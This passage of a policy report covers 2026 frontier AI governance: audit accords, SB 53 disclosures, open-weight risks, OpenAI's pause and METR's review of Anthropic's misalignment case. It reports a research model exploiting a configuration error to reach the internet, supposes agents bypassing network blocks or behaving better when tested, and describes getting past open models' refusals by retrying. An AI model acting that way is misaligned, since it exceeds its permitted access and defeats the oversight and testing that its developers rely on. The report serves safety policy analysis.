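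The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, similar to the way banks check their own risks. They cover training as well as released products. In the first layer, the company's own controls should prevent or detect risks involving biology and chemistry, as well as incidents such as a model under test getting onto the internet and probing a hospital's network. In the second, a separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

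The accord covers only companies that sign it, and Amazon, which also develops large models, did not. Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it as morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

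The outside auditor is the most useful addition, but the company can choose its own auditor. The board committee's independence also depends on who controls the board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles for it. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also govern the overall pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to stop AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

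Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. An ordinary auditor may see only the documents a company prepares, while an embedded evaluator could read internal discussions and look at models months before release. In September, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and it has begun working with them. But access doesn't guarantee that evaluators can publish what they find. METR's staff saw a great deal at Anthropic this autumn, and the company removed much of the best evidence from their report. A law could deal with this by letting evaluators send the full report to a regulator.

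Amodei's speed limit would restrict how fast AI could be used to build better AI. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). The limit would most affect the companies that had automated the most research, and training compute wouldn't measure how much they had automated.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself because a slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. Amodei's call for legislation partly addresses this objection, since legislators would make the final decision, but they would start from a draft by one of the companies they were regulating.

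California may act sooner than Congress. On November 18, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down and could cap recursive self-improvement. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so legislators would have to decide whether that includes a two-person start-up. The recommendations are not yet law. Moses explains that developers can choose whether to be audited under SB 813, which Newsom recently signed.

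### What companies must disclose and what they can define

Duties that cover a whole company can reveal risks that a test of a finished product would miss. The table shows how SB 53 imposes such duties and how much it leaves the developer to decide.

| Subject | What a large developer must disclose | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of models | Summaries for the state of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | How to assess the risk; it can also propose a different reasonable schedule |
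| Security | A public description of how it protects unreleased model weights | How strong the protection is |
| Dangerous abilities | Its thresholds and how it tests for them | Where to set the thresholds |
| Incidents | Confidential reports to the state | Whether an event fits the legal definition, in the first instance |

The information on internal use is probably the most valuable. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, perhaps to write security software or train the next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer privately using a powerful model to trade on financial markets. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not cover such internal use. Company-wide duties can also cover a stolen algorithm or a disloyal employee, which no test of a model would reveal.

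Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, then uses their disclosures to check them and to write better rules later. This is sensible when nobody knows which practices work best, but it lets two companies follow the law while promising very different things.

SB 53 also lets California's attorney general seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company with a vaguer framework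 would have been harder to accuse, so the fines give developers a reason to promise less.

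## Two hard cases: published model weights and harm no user intends

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but neither the state nor the developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on November 4, 2026.

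### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

When people use a closed model such as Claude, their requests pass through a provider that can ask who they are, block or record requests, and close their accounts. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it on their own machines without Moonshot receiving their requests. Moonshot could forbid hacking in its licence, but it would have no way to detect a breach. It also can't withdraw copies that people already have or repair weak safeguards in them.

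Before publishing a model, a developer can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Attackers may not need to reverse it. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

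Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a newer open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found something similar in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks.

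### How far open models trail closed ones

Losing these controls would matter less if open models were years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure built for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had appeared. The best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

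The lag varies a lot between releases. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the laboratories' best systems.

Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. Barry's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag may have changed.

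Two governments have tested Chinese open models themselves. AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and they contain no defenders.

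The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test. CAISI had written the test itself, so the model could not have seen the questions in training.

The same problem appears more widely. *How far behind are open models?*, a post comparing results from 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see.

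| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release; 93 days on December 3 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in general | 4–6 months on public tests; 8–10 on private ones |

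These figures cover different models, dates and skills, so they don't contradict each other. The cybersecurity estimates are the relevant ones for a rule about hacking. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

### How long a restriction lasts

The lag limits how long it is useful to restrict who may use a closed model, or what for:

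*useful life of a restriction = time until an equivalent open model appears − time taken to impose the restriction*

If a government had decided on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to restrict models that capable, and had needed 90 days to write the rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been available for 26 days before the rule took effect. If the lag between the two models had been 200 days, roughly what Barry found for hacking, the rule would have been useful for 110 days. A developer can act faster than a government because it can restrict a model from the day it is released.

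Anthropic's experience with Mythos fits this calculation quite well. The company restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and predicted in June that many rivals would match it within six to twelve months. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived", naming GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate is slightly lower, putting GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of roughly February to April, around or shortly before Mythos Preview. Either way, when Anthropic introduced its three levels of verified access on October 6, attackers could already download a model with many of the same skills.

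An open model changes the baseline for measuring uplift in the misuse formula. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 6% with an open model and 7% with a closed model. Keeping the attacker away from the closed model then lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point, while its filters inconvenience the bank's security tester as much as before. A developer could therefore review each restriction whenever an open model catches up, and relax those that now mostly affect honest customers.

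There are reasons not to relax restrictions on closed models too quickly. Many people who misuse AI are not very determined, and a closed service is easier to use than a downloaded model. Attackers who stay on the closed service also leave records that investigators can study. And each new closed model has abilities that no open model has yet, so a restriction on Mythos 5.2 still gives defenders some time, though one on Mythos Preview no longer gives much.

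### Controls that remain after release

A developer can no longer control a model once it has published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had made the model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without training a new base model, so a limit on pretraining loss would have missed the improvement. A test before publication has to be stricter than one for a closed model. It should measure what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, and account for the better tools that users will later connect to it. A government can require such a test of developers within its jurisdiction, but the US and the EU cannot order a company in Beijing to keep its weights private.

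Companies that host open models are another point of control. Large models need more hardware than most people own. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 14 of them to hold the model. Many users will instead pay a hosting company, which can verify customers and watch for misuse much as Anthropic does.

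A customer who dislikes those checks can use a less careful host, or rent chips and run the model themselves. Sixteen H100s cost $32 an hour at $2 each. Their total processing performance is about 253,000, which is 2% of the amount the November chip rule counts as significant. Controls designed to stop someone training a frontier model therefore do almost nothing to stop someone running one. Hosting companies also have less control as small models improve, because people can run those models on their own hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

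Criminal law applies to hacking whichever model the hacker used, without a list of approved users or a judgement about the model's purpose. But to trace the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic relied on records of what the hackers had asked Claude. A downloaded model leaves no such records with its developer, so police would have to find the hacker's own computer, which may be in a country that won't cooperate.

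Better defences work against every attacker, including unidentified ones. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have urged organisations to prepare. In the newsletter's view, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can limit strong hacking abilities to well-meaning people, and it agrees with them.

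Defenders can have little time to act, as an Epoch AI experiment with Firefox shows. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so a security fix can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, and it produced working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Shipping fixes sooner would help equally whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or no model.

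### The case for publishing anyway

AISI, which worries about open models more than most, also lists their advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Users can adapt the model to a specialised task, and its developer can't later change or discontinue their copy. That last advantage would have addressed one of the Pentagon's complaints about Claude. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models also tend to be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

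Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people have built without asking anyone's permission. A New Zealand broadcaster is making speech models for the Māori language, a market too small to interest large companies. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a model that runs on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium published its national model's weights, data and training code.

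Mozilla campaigns for open technology and chose favourable examples, but they are persuasive. Most are models that nobody would restrict. A rule that delayed only the most capable hacking models, for instance, wouldn't affect a cassava model. The argument is harder for models like GLM-5.3, whose skills help both attackers and defenders. A volunteer who maintains widely used software can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, but the volunteer and a criminal can both download GLM-5.3 today. Who gains more depends mainly on whether volunteers can repair flaws as quickly as criminals can exploit them, and the backlog of unpatched flaws found with Mythos suggests that at present they often can't.

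According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have kept American companies from publishing new models, but it would not have deleted existing copies or stopped Chinese releases.

### OpenAI's September pause

All of this concerns people who might misuse a model, but in September 2026 OpenAI had a problem that involved no such person. On September 20 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training by October 24, when Reuters published the story.

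A check on customers would have found nothing, because no customer was hostile. A usage policy would not have helped either, because nobody had asked for anything it forbids. Laws such as SB 53 do cover OpenAI because of its size, but that coverage does not depend on how a model behaves, and nobody could have predicted from the company's revenue that this model would do something unexpected in September.

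In response, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone must first notice the problem and give the order, and an agent taking three actions a second could then take about 100 more before it stopped.

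These precautions depend on the stage a model has reached, regardless of who is using it or why. It helps that they don't require OpenAI to predict what the model will try to do, because that is much harder to test than what it can do.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Its tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is what it actually does across the situations it encounters. Suppose two AI agents are each told to collect some data, but the network blocks the download. One reports the problem, and the other looks for a way around the block. They might get the same score on a hacking test, since both could get around the block if a tester asked them to.

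Testing for an ability differs from testing for a tendency. One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, so testers can give it hints, better tools and many attempts. To measure a tendency, they need to know how often the behaviour occurs without encouragement. If they tell the model to escape, they are testing only its ability to do so.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose an agent tries to bypass a block once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who watched 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of seeing no attempts, while a company that gave the agent a million tasks a month would have about 100. The testers would also need tasks that resemble the company's real work, and a model that detected it was being tested might behave better than usual.

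A capability threshold therefore identifies models that could do serious damage, but it gives little information about which of them will try to. Some developers also test how their models tend to behave. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes separate claims about what the company's models can do secretly, whether they pursue goals Anthropic doesn't want them to (misalignment), and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

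### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well.

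The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's reasoning without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

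Anthropic expresses more confidence in its models' behaviour than in its ability to contain them. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have undetected severe misalignment that shows up in all settings. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists for its case is that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

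The agreement between METR and Anthropic is reassuring about July's models but offers little comfort about later ones. The formula for misuse gives zero when nobody intends harm, but a similar one works for an agent's own behaviour:

*expected incidents = number of tasks × chance that the model attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds*

The agent that does a million tasks a month makes 100 hacking attempts. If it is poor at hacking and only 1% of them succeed, the company can expect one incident a month. If its successor makes as many attempts but half succeed, the company can expect 50. To get back to one, the company would have to reduce attempts from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 500,000. To show with 95% confidence that it had done so, it would need to run about 1.5 million realistic test tasks without seeing an attempt.

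As models improve, a developer that has relied on their limits needs much better evidence about their behaviour, or much stronger containment, before the next model is ready. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than four months after the date its risk assessment covered. Counting attempts alone probably won't be enough at these rates, which is one reason to study what happens inside a model as well as what it does.

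Outside evaluators have begun to collect some of this evidence across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These agents have no outside customers, so customer checks would not cover them.

### When everyone follows the rules

Some harms build up without a bad user or a misbehaving model, because many people each do something acceptable. Suppose 1,000 scientists in a field each write two papers a year, and AI lets each of them add a third, minor one. If every paper gets two reviews, the field needs 6,000 reviews a year instead of 4,000.

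A scientist who uses a chatbot to finish a minor paper breaks no law or usage policy. The chatbot needs no dangerous ability, and the developer would see only a request for help with an introduction. Many such papers together overload the moderators, but no single scientist is responsible. Testing the model before release wouldn't have helped much, because the skill that produces thin papers also helps a researcher with poor English explain an important result.

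Journals could agree on an actor-based rule, such as a limit of two papers a year for each scientist. This wouldn't limit the total number of papers, since more people could submit and co-authors could take turns submitting.

The number of submissions tracks the moderators' workload well, but it is a poor measure of whether science is getting worse. To find that out, the managers could ask experts to grade a random sample of papers from before and after the increase, without telling them which were which.
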